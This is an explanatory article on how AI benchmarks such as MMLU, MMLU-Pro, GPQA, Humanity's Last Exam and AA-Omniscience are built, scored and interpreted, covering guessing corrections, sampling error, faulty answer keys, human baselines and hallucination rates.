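# Benchmarks for knowledge, planning and causal reasoning in AI: what they measure and how they are used to set risk thresholds

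## How a benchmark turns answers into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Some benchmarks are exams in factual subjects. Others test whether a model can plan how to move blocks from one arrangement to another, or work out the effect of changing one variable in a causal system. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 283 benchmarks for language models alone. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and they also use scores on some tests, especially in biology, to help decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. These uses mostly start from the percentage of items the model got right, which doesn't show the many choices that went into calculating it.

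### From text to a grade

Developers optimise a language model to predict the next word in a sequence (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An exam question is also text to continue, so an examiner can get an answer either by reading the probabilities or by letting the model write.

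Multiple-choice questions can be scored using the model's probabilities. The software gives the model the question, the options and the word "Answer:", then takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes this as the standard protocol for MMLU, a large set of exam questions across academic and professional subjects. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) uses a variant that scores the whole text of each option by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens and adjusting for length, so that an option's length does not determine the result. Both methods need access to the model's probabilities, which was not available to the CompMath-MCQ study for closed commercial models. Those models had to write out their answers, and a program then searched the text for the answer.

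Finding the answer in a model's response can be difficult, and the method used affects the score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran a small open model once through 1,319 school mathematics problems and graded the same output with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37%. Looking for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign gave 54.59%, because that rule sometimes picked up intermediate arithmetic. In a separate experiment on 1,000 MMLU questions, another small model scored between 75% and 77% under three sound set-ups. Under a fourth, where the scorer looked for the answer letter at a position that did not fit the prompt format, it scored 21.1%, which is lower than random guessing would score. A competent laboratory would notice an error that large. The two-point spread among the sound set-ups is probably the more realistic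 worry, because rival models are often no further apart than that.

Some evaluators now use a second language model to extract the answer from a response. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) instructs the second model to report only which option the first model settled on, without solving the question itself. The second model also flags responses that contain no clear answer or conflicting answers.

Short free answers raise a different problem, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. In mathematics, rule-based software can check whether two expressions are equivalent. In most other subjects, benchmarks increasingly use a language model to compare the response with a reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested such graders on mathematics problems whose answers software could check. It measured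 agreement with the software's verdicts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. DeepSeek v3 reached 0.98 with the reference answer but only 0.72 without it. Multiple-choice versions of the same problems reached 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they could not solve without seeing the options.

For other tasks, software can check the result directly. It can run a program against tests, or follow a plan step by step to see whether it reaches the goal. This requires no reference answer, so an unusual but correct solution still counts. But the checker can be wrong. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions.

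### Correcting for guessing

A multiple-choice score includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. Its score p is then k + (1 − k)c, where c is the guessing floor, the score random guessing earns. Solving for k gives the standard correction:

k = (p − c)/(1 − c)

With four options, c is 0.25, so a score of 43.9% becomes 0.189/0.75, or about 25%. The correction matters most for low scores, and it lowers a score of 94% only to 92%.

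A model can often beat even guessing without seeing the question, because wrong options often look wrong on their own. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose among the options with the question removed, and it got 39% on MMLU. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options per item, it got 41%, where even guessing would get 10%. If the correction for guessing on MMLU uses 0.39 instead of 0.25, the corrected value of that 43.9% drops from 25% to 8%. This is a pessimistic estimate, since the small model was trained specifically to answer without the question, and a model that sees the question may not rely on the same cues. Still, 25% is the lowest defensible guessing rate for a four-option test, and the real rate may be higher.

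### Examples, reasoning, tools and repeated attempts

A model can get very different scores on the same questions depending on how it is prompted. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question. A few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the question to show the model the expected format. The order of the examples can also matter. Verma moved a small model's score on 1,000 MMLU questions from 35.8% to 69.8% by reordering the same five examples. The experiment covered only one model and five orderings, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect typically is. But it does show that "five-shot MMLU" is an incomplete description of a test, since it leaves out the order of the examples.

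Letting the model write out intermediate steps usually matters more on hard problems. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so later steps can use the partial results it has already written. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of such steps before answering. The letter-probability method makes little sense for these models because they work through the problem before giving a letter.

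Models also need enough tokens to finish their answers. In another of Verma's experiments, the same model answered the same school mathematics problems under different limits, scoring 0.08% with eight tokens per response and 93.18% with 1,024. With its reasoning mode on and a limit of 256, the model used all its tokens on reasoning, never reached an answer field, and scored 8.4%.

Testing frontier models with a large token allowance is expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page of test results for the model Anthropic released in November 2026, reports 275 million output tokens for one pass through the firm's tests, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. Each task took about 44 minutes and cost $26.54. A score at that setting describes what the model can do with a large budget, and a user on a cheaper setting may get worse results.

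Tools change the task. A calculator or the ability to run code prevents arithmetic errors. Internet access turns a test of recall into a test of search, and it may let the model find the benchmark's answers online. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by government evaluators from the US, the UK, the EU and elsewhere, recommends turning off internet access unless the task requires it.

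When a model attempts each item several times, the benchmark needs a rule for combining the results, and the choice of rule can affect the score more than the choice of model. If a model has a 30% chance of answering an item correctly on each of five independent tries, its expected average score is 30%. Under "pass@5", which counts the item as solved if any try succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If at least three of the five must be right, it is 16%. Pass@5 is a fair measure when users can easily recognise a correct answer, as with code that has tests, but it overstates how well a model performs for users who can't.

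Elicitation means using prompts, tools or extra training to bring out a model's best performance. How much is appropriate depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A safety evaluator who wants to know the most a model could do should put a lot of effort into elicitation, while someone choosing a customer-service model wants to know how it scores under ordinary use.

### Sampling error

A benchmark contains some questions and not others, and a different draw would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating the items as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. If each item is simply right or wrong, and the items are independent, the standard error of a score p on n items is

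√(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For 94% on 198 items (the size of GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that specialists wrote) the standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06/198), or 1.7 percentage points, and the margin is about 3.3 points either way.

If a second model scores 91% on the same test, combining the two errors in the usual way gives a margin of about 5.2 points on the difference, so the three-point lead could easily be luck. Miller points out that comparing the models item by item gives a smaller margin, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. If their results correlate at 0.5, the margin shrinks to about 3.7 points, which is still larger than the lead.

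The true error can be larger than the formula suggests for two reasons. First, items may come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, and these provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated items. On one reading test, Miller found that the proper standard error was three times the naive one. Second, elicitation uses some of the items, which leaves fewer for the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to adjust prompts on one part of a benchmark and report the score on another, with 20% to 30% of the items held back for the score as a starting point. On a 198-item test, that leaves about 50 items for the score and roughly doubles the margin of error.

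Scores also vary from run to run because software normally picks tokens partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. Running each item several times and averaging the results reduces this variation, but not the uncertainty from having too few items.

### Human baselines and saturation

A model's percentage score is easier to interpret next to a human score. An expert baseline is the score of human specialists on the same items under stated conditions, and those conditions can determine whether the humans or the model score higher. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state at least how long the participants had and what resources they could use. Its reasoning is that people, like models, underperform without time, tools and motivation.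 A weak human sample makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

A line marked "human" on a benchmark chart can represent very different people and amounts of effort. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 fact checkers online, paid them £15 an hour, and let them use the internet and AI tools so long as they did not rely on AI alone. They were careful non-specialists who averaged about three minutes per item. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, draws on baselines in which professionals had eight hours for a single research-engineering task. They also had AI tools, which METR notes may have raised their scores.

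Readers often cannot tell which kind of line it is. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed 101 benchmark reports for models that handle images and text. It found a human baseline in 49, and only one of those stated a time limit.

A benchmark can still be useful after models pass the human score, because their scores can still differ above it. It stops being useful when it is saturated, meaning that the leading models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues built a saturation index from the gap between the best and fifth-best models, divided by the statistical error of that gap. A gap of one standard error gives an index of 0.37, a gap of half a standard error gives 0.78, and they call a benchmark highly saturated at 0.7 or above. Of 60 well-known language benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated. The index tended to be higher for older benchmarks and lower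 for larger ones. Keeping the questions secret made no detectable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

The figure of 29 is sensitive to how the index estimates error. The index deliberately treats a test of n items as if it had only √n, which widens the estimated error and makes models look more alike. Using n instead leaves the ranking of benchmarks much the same but moves more than four in five of them between the index's five bands. The index also measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other, so a benchmark can count as saturated whether those scores cluster around 40% or 95%. Akhtar and colleagues call clustering at low scores stagnation, and a better generation of models may spread the scores out again. Saturation at high scores can be good news, because if the test was sound, the models have mastered the task.

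### Three claims from one score

If a model scores 94% on 198 biology questions, the narrowest claim is that it answers that share of them correctly under the conditions of the test. This claim needs little evidence beyond the score, provided the grading worked, and it holds even if the model had memorised the answer key.

A second claim is that the model has an ability, such as expert knowledge of biology. Part of the gap between a benchmark score and this claim is statistical. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute in February 2026, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The 3.3-point margin above applies to the second quantity. In NIST's analysis of 22 models, some pairs differed reliably on the GPQA Diamond questions themselves but not on the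 wider population. The rest of the gap is conceptual, since adding more questions of the same kind would not settle whether such questions measure expertise. A construct is the ability a test is meant to measure, such as biological knowledge or planning. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the construct.

The third claim is that the model will perform outside the test, for instance by helping someone through a laboratory procedure. Even small changes of format can lower scores a lot. When Chandak and colleagues removed the answer options from GPQA Diamond questions that had a single clear answer without them, scores fell by more than 20% across the models they tested, which date from mid-2025 or earlier. A user with a real problem seldom supplies four options, one of them correct. The user may also describe the problem badly, leave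 out the detail that matters, or misapply a good answer, and a benchmark that sends finished questions straight to the model doesn't test for these errors.

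## Factual knowledge: MMLU and its successors

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) was the standard benchmark for language models for about four years after its release in 2020. Despite its name, it mainly tests knowledge, using four-option questions from school, university and professional exams. A high score shows that a model can pick out many correct facts. Other tests are needed to show whether it could state those facts without seeing the options, or would admit when it doesn't know an answer.

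### How researchers built MMLU

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) designed the test in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* to measure what models had learned from training on much of the internet. Existing tests of language and common sense were quickly becoming too easy for models. Models had overtaken humans on one popular set of tests within a year, and had roughly matched them on its harder successor about a year after its release. The new test would cover material that people have to study.

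Students collected 15,908 questions for MMLU by hand from free online sources. Some were practice questions for the US Medical Licensing Examination or the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for admission to graduate school. Others came from undergraduate courses and from material for readers of Oxford University Press books. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to virology and professional law. The released test has 14,042 items (the paper gives 14,079), and the rest are used as solved examples in prompts or for tuning. Professional law has 1,534 items and college chemistry has 100, so if every item counts equally, law weighs about fifteen times as much in the final score.

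One easy question is when in pregnancy morning sickness is usually a problem, and the answer is the first trimester. A harder one describes a man with low blood calcium after thyroid cancer surgery, during which the surgeons tied off several bleeding vessels in his neck. The candidate has to say which damaged vessel explains the calcium level. This requires no calculation, but the candidate must know three facts: the parathyroid glands regulate calcium, the inferior thyroid artery supplies them, and that artery branches off the thyrocervical trunk, which is one of the options.

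People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 34.5% on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 89.8% without testing a group of experts. They used the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile where they could find one (about 87% for the medical licensing exam) and made educated guesses for the other subjects. The estimate therefore represents a hypothetical panel with a top candidate in every subject, and no single person would come close to it.

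The largest version of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU with five solved examples in the prompt. Three smaller versions scored about 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The largest version's results by subject ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. They did not follow the order in which people learn subjects, since it scored 47.4% in college medicine but only 29.9% in elementary mathematics. When Hendrycks and colleagues prompted it with the acronym for the order of arithmetic operations, it spelled the acronym out correctly, but it gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2. A low subject score could therefore mean that a model had the relevant fact but failed to apply it.

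### From 44% to a plateau

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and then scores mostly stopped rising. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the leading models of early and mid-2024 scored between about 86% and 87%, with the newest, GPT-4o, at 87.4%. GPT-4o had gained more than ten points on a test of competition mathematics, so models were still improving at skills that MMLU hardly measured.

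Developers now advertise results on other benchmarks. OpenAI's 2026 launch page for GPT-6 Astra leads with scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (interactive puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench (exploiting software flaws). These tests also leave almost no room to measure further improvement.

Wang and colleagues suggested that bad questions had limited the score models could reach on MMLU, and that the best models were already at that limit. An audit published the same month provides a way to check this.

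### Errors in the answer key

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts go through 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, 5,700 in all. The experts looked up the original source of a question where they could find it. They first judged whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether that option matched MMLU's answer key. The checked set is called MMLU-Redux. Weighting each subject by its size, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU items have one of these faults:

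| Fault | Estimated share of MMLU items |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |
| No correct option | 0.62% |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% |
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% |

Virology was by far the worst subject. The experts found faults in 57 of the 100 questions they checked, and the answer key was wrong in 33 of those. One faulty question presents sending the American army to West Africa as a way to prevent Ebola outbreaks. The next worst subjects were logical fallacies with 26 faulty questions, college chemistry with 25, professional law with 18 and human sexuality with 17. Virology has only 166 questions in the full test, so it has a limited effect on the total. Professional law has 1,534, so an 18% error rate implies roughly 276 faulty questions, or nearly a third of all those in MMLU.

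A perfect test-taker would lose every item with a wrong key, and so score at most about 98.6%. If it also lost every item with any other fault, its maximum would be 93.5%. A more likely score is about 97%, which assumes that the test-taker reads unclear questions as their writers meant them, chooses at random between two correct options, and guesses among all four when none is correct. GPT-4o's score rose to 88.7% when it reasoned step by step, still almost five points below the lowest of these figures, so faulty items cannot be the main reason for the plateau. They matter more in later results, because two models at 94% and 96% may differ mostly in how they handle faulty questions.

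Gema and colleagues also argue that the errors distort rankings, but their evidence for this is weaker. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, ranked 16th on virology when all items were counted and tied for first when only the sound ones were. However, only 43 items were sound, and the ten models in the comparison were all within three correct answers of each other. In human sexuality, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 37% to 94%, but dropping the 17 faulty questions out of 100 could have raised it to 45% at most. The scores on the full question set came from HELM, a separate Stanford evaluation project, so a difference in prompting or grading probably accounts for most of the jump.

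In a few subjects, models matched the answer key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, which Gema and colleagues read as a possible sign of leaked answers. But in the two subjects they name, most of the faulty questions had more than one correct option, so a model can match the key without having seen it.

### Questions tied to one country

Some questions are clear only if the reader assumes an American setting. The law and accounting questions rely on US rules without specifying the country, and Gema and colleagues found a virology question about "the Latino population". One sample question in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper asks which of four older women is most likely to show osteoporosis, and the options are Hispanic American, African American, Asian American and Native American. Another asks how many times to try inserting a cannula before handing over to a senior colleague,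 which must depend partly on the hospital.

This became a practical problem once researchers translated MMLU to test models in other languages. Even a perfect Hindi translation of a question about American contract law still tests knowledge of American contract law. For Global MMLU, a multilingual version from 2024, Singh and colleagues checked which questions were culturally biased. Gema and colleagues report that their own audit found a similar Western bias. Ni and colleagues list cultural and linguistic bias among the three main problems of language-model benchmarks in general.

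A score on a translated test therefore combines how well a model handles the language with how much it knows about a country where most speakers of that language don't live. A model could do well on MMLU in Hindi while knowing little about Indian law. Fixing this requires writing new questions for each place, which costs far more than translation.

### MMLU-Pro and step-by-step reasoning

Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro to separate the leading models' scores again. They first ran eight small models on MMLU and discarded every question that more than four of them answered correctly, which removed 5,886 questions, or 42%. They then added problems from a science and engineering website and from two collections of university-level problems. GPT-4-Turbo wrote extra wrong options to bring each question from four options to ten. Finally, human experts checked the answers, and a second model flagged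 "wrong" options that might be right for the experts to recheck. In the MMLU questions alone, the experts confirmed that 1,953 options marked wrong were right. The finished test has 12,032 questions, of which 83% kept all ten options.

Discarding easy questions tends to retain those with wrong answer keys, because models that answer them correctly are marked wrong, which makes the questions look hard. The experts found 350 incorrect answers among the 8,051 MMLU questions that remained, about 4%, while Gema and colleagues estimated that 1.4% of all MMLU questions had wrong keys. The two teams classified errors differently, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is in the expected direction. Gema and colleagues note that some of the original errors got past the review into MMLU-Pro.

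MMLU-Pro separated models more clearly than MMLU did. GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by about one point on MMLU and by nine on MMLU-Pro, where it scored 72.6%.

It also changed what the score depends on. The following table compares answering immediately with writing out the reasoning first:

| Model | MMLU, immediate | MMLU, with steps | MMLU-Pro, immediate | MMLU-Pro, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
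| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 88.7% | 53.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.7% | 86.5% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 62.7% | 31.5% | 35.4% |

A typical MMLU item requires the model to recall one or two facts, and writing more text doesn't help much if the model lacks them. Many of the added problems require a formula and then several calculations, each using the previous result. A model that must answer with a letter immediately cannot write down the intermediate results.

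MMLU-Pro is a harder exam than MMLU but a worse test of factual knowledge. Experts who reviewed 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes on MMLU-Pro attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to arithmetic. The original MMLU is closer to a pure knowledge test, and Paquin and Jain (2026) reach a similar view in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, based on a statistical analysis of item difficulty.

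Models have since largely mastered MMLU-Pro, as they did MMLU. In November 2025 it was still one of ten tests in the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that the firm then replaced it, along with two other tests that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists two tests under general knowledge: a 1,000-question revision of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, and AA-Omniscience, which has no answer options and penalizes wrong answers.

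### Recognising an answer and recalling it

In ordinary use, knowing a fact means being able to state it when it's needed. MMLU tests the easier skill of recognising the fact in a list of four options. Someone who could never name the artery behind the thyroid, for instance, might still identify it by ruling out the other three vessels. Knowing a fact also differs from knowing whether one knows it. A person who says "I'm not sure" at the right moments is more useful than one who always has an answer, even if both would get the same exam mark.

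Shuffling the answer options or rewording the instructions can change a model's MMLU score, although neither should matter if the model solidly knows the answers. Paquin and Jain cite several studies from 2024 in which such changes altered the ranking of models. When Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable prompts, a model's MMLU score typically varied by four to five points, and by 11 at most. Four of the models they tested scored between 78% and 82%, so the choice of prompt could easily have reversed their order. On MMLU-Pro, scores typically varied by about two points, and by 3.7 at most.

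These effects are large when comparing two models, but small next to the 50 or 60 points by which the same models beat guessing. The models of 2024 had most of the knowledge that MMLU tests, though a minority of their answers depended on how the questions were presented.

Removing the answer options lowers scores more, as Chandak and colleagues found with science questions. Their small model scored above chance without seeing the questions, which shows that the options themselves carry information a model can use in place of facts it doesn't know. The number of options also affects difficulty. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) makes MMLU-Pro questions harder just by adding plausible wrong answers, while the fact being tested stays the same.

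MMLU is hard to convert into a test of recall. One chemistry question requires picking the false statement out of four about the lanthanide elements, so it can't be answered if the options are removed. So researchers who want to measure recall have mostly written new questions with short, definite answers.

### Scoring "I don't know"

A recall test that reports only the percentage correct still rewards guessing, since a wrong answer costs no more than a blank. Hendrycks and colleagues had seen early on that models were poor judges of their own knowledge. GPT-3's average confidence was off from its actual accuracy by up to 24 points in some subjects. Asked how many chromosomes human body cells contain, it answered 23 with 97.5% confidence. (There are 23 pairs, so 46.)

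SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, treats declining to answer as an outcome of its own. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, Wei and colleagues, who made the test, suggested giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −p for a wrong answer, then taking the average. The size of the penalty determines when a guess is worth making. If a model has probability q of being right, a guess earns q − (1 − q)p on average, which is above zero only when

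q > p/(1 + p)

With p = 1, the model should answer whenever its confidence is above 50%. Raising p to 9 raises that threshold to 90%, which might suit a medical setting better.

AA-Omniscience uses p = 1. Its first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and threw out those that were ambiguous or too easy for current models. The models get no search or other tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of a kind of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A response of "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty as not attempted.

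Write c, p, i and a for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions (p here is a count, no longer the penalty). The main score, which runs from −100 to 100, is

100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate":

i/(p + i + a)

This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or got partly right. People often mistake it for the share of a model's answers that are wrong.

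When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 at high effort and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but both guessed too often to get the highest score. That went to Claude 4.1 Opus, which scored 4.8 with 36% accuracy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' results page for a version released in October 2026, lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 67 and 79% accuracy. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the old one. Comparing scores across the two versions therefore, if anything, understates the rise since 2025.

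The published figures are enough to work out roughly how many of every 100 questions each model got wrong:

| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |

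By this calculation, Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus had a year earlier, yet it gives well under half as many wrong answers because it answers more questions correctly. When it lacks the answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than not. Hallucination rates are hard to compare between models because each model's rate covers a different set of questions, and those a strong model misses are probably the hardest.

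A model can also get a low rate by answering few questions. On the current version, Gemini 4 Carbon (at medium effort) and Gemini 4 Argon (at high effort) share the lowest rate, 4%. But LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%, and in an earlier snapshot from Artificial Analysis another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, was first at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and a score of 0, and that score would have ranked fourth out of 36 at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that no model they tested came close to declining everything, since all of them attempted at least 42% of the questions.

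The best evidence that recalling facts and recognizing when one lacks them are separate abilities comes from two successive OpenAI models. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate at maximum effort fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The model had become much more likely to decline a question when it lacked the answer, but had not learned many more facts than its predecessor. An exam scored like MMLU would have shown only the modest gain in accuracy.

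A model's willingness to answer depends partly on the confidence threshold it uses, as well as on how well it can judge its own knowledge. Under the scoring rule, a model should answer whenever its confidence is above 50%, but the prompt only instructs it to answer if confident and to treat declining as better than being wrong. A cautious model might reasonably answer only above 80%, and would lose points on questions it would probably have answered correctly.

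All these figures measure recall without search, but many people now use models that can look things up. Jackson and colleagues argue that recall still matters for these models, because a model needs some background knowledge to search well. A model that doesn't recognise an acronym in a question may search for the wrong thing, and one that can't tell what it already knows will search when it doesn't need to or fail to search when it should.

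## Expert-level questions: GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

Once models had caught up with ordinary exams, researchers turned to questions that only specialists could answer. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which researchers at New York University and Anthropic released in 2023, consists of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, selected to be answerable by specialists but not by other people. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) followed in January 2025 with questions from more than a hundred subjects, selected because the AI models of the day got them wrong. Selecting questions this way made HLE much harder for models, but it also let in more questions with wrong answer keys.

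### How GPQA's makers wrote and checked the questions

Specialists wrote and checked the GPQA questions, for average pay of almost $100 an hour. A second specialist in the same field answered each question and commented on it, the writer revised it once, and a third specialist answered the new version. Three non-specialists with advanced training in other fields also tried each question. They could use the web freely, earned large bonuses for correct answers, and spent more than 35 minutes per question on average.

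The questions are called "Google-proof" because capable people from outside the field, with half an hour to search, mostly couldn't find the answers or didn't recognise them. The answers may still be somewhere on the web. According to LabIndex, an online index of benchmarks, specialists answered 65% of the questions correctly and non-specialists 34%, or about 53% and 12% after the standard correction for guessing.

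The specialists' 65% score reflects both their mistakes and faults in the questions. In about a quarter of the cases where specialists disagreed with the question's writer, their comments showed that they had made a mistake. Discounting these mistakes raises agreement to 74%, so up to 26% of the original questions may have had no single defensible answer.

The documentation for the UK government's *GPQA*, a ready-to-run version of the test, includes a sample question about which of four energy gaps would let a physicist tell two short-lived quantum states apart. The solver has to know that a short lifetime makes a state's energy uncertain, calculate that uncertainty, and choose a gap that exceeds it. *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, an essay from the publication From the New World, argues that GPQA measures the retrieval of information more than reasoning. This question partly supports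 that view, because anyone who remembers the relation between lifetime and energy needs only a line of arithmetic to finish. But the question doesn't name the relation, so the solver has to recognise that it applies. That skill is a large part of what physics training teaches, and a search engine is little help to people without it because they don't know what to search for.

### The Diamond subset and its human score

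Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if both specialists answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a mistake that was clear in hindsight. Most non-specialists also had to get it wrong. The rule about specialists removed many faulty questions, since both specialists had independently reached the writer's answer on most of those that remained.

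The same selection rules affect the human scores. LabIndex lists specialist accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%, but Diamond includes only questions that at least one of the two specialists answered correctly, so the figure could not have been below 50%. If it averages over both specialists, they were both right on about 63% of the questions. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky, and a new group of specialists would probably score lower.

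The UK government documentation gives a different expert baseline, 69.7%, and credits it to the original GPQA paper. The figure appears to come from OpenAI, which recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions in 2024. They had no part in selecting the questions, so 69.7% is probably the fairer estimate. A model that scored 75% would be above this baseline but below the other. The non-specialists' score on Diamond is not a useful baseline, because questions were included only if most non-specialists got them wrong.

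### Building Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI organised HLE and described the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in Nature. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also be a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

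Before submitting a question, contributors had to test it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more OpenAI models if it had no image. A question with a short exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question still qualified if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions qualified. Reviewers with graduate degrees then reviewed each of these one to three times and helped the writers improve them. The organisers and a second round of reviewers picked the final set, of which 2,500 questions are public and others remain private. Mathematics makes up 41% of the public set.

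HLE's reviewers checked whether a question followed the guidelines, but the organisers did not expect them to verify the whole solution. GPQA's specialists, by contrast, had to answer each question themselves. HLE also has no expert baseline comparable to GPQA's.

On the finished version of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. The organisers had used both models to filter the questions, so low scores were largely guaranteed. The two models got some questions right only because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the filtering, scored 25.3%. The organisers warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

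### Why filtering against models collects wrong keys

As with MMLU-Pro, filtering out questions that models answer correctly tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys. If the models used for filtering answer 80% of the other 950 correctly, 190 of those remain. Nearly all of the 50 also remain, say 48, because even a correct answer doesn't match the key. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 20% (48 of 238).

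In general, if a share e of submitted questions have wrong keys, and shares w and s of the wrong-key and sound questions survive the filter, the share of wrong keys afterwards is

ew/(ew + (1 − e)s)

Better filter models make s smaller and the problem worse. If they answered 95% of the sound questions correctly, only about 48 of those would remain, and half of the remaining test would have wrong answer keys. For HLE, roughly 19% of attempts got past the models, close to the 24% in the first example. The comparison is loose because many attempts were probably revisions of the same question, but it shows how much work the filter left for the human reviewers.

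For the same reason, questions that models fail are a good place to look for errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong answers in the key for a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions, and none in the two other multiple-choice exams it checked. The other rechecked questions were hard, depended on an image, or referred to other questions that the models hadn't seen. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) uses a more general method. It flags questions whose pattern of right and wrong answers across models fits poorly with the models' overall scores, such as those that weak models get right and strong ones miss. Across nine benchmarks, human reviewers confirmed clear flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions.

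### Audits and corrections

HLE's organisers offered rewards for error reports until March 2025. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* results page, they then removed the confirmed errors, along with questions that a model could answer only by searching and whose answers were easy to find online. Model scores stayed about the same.

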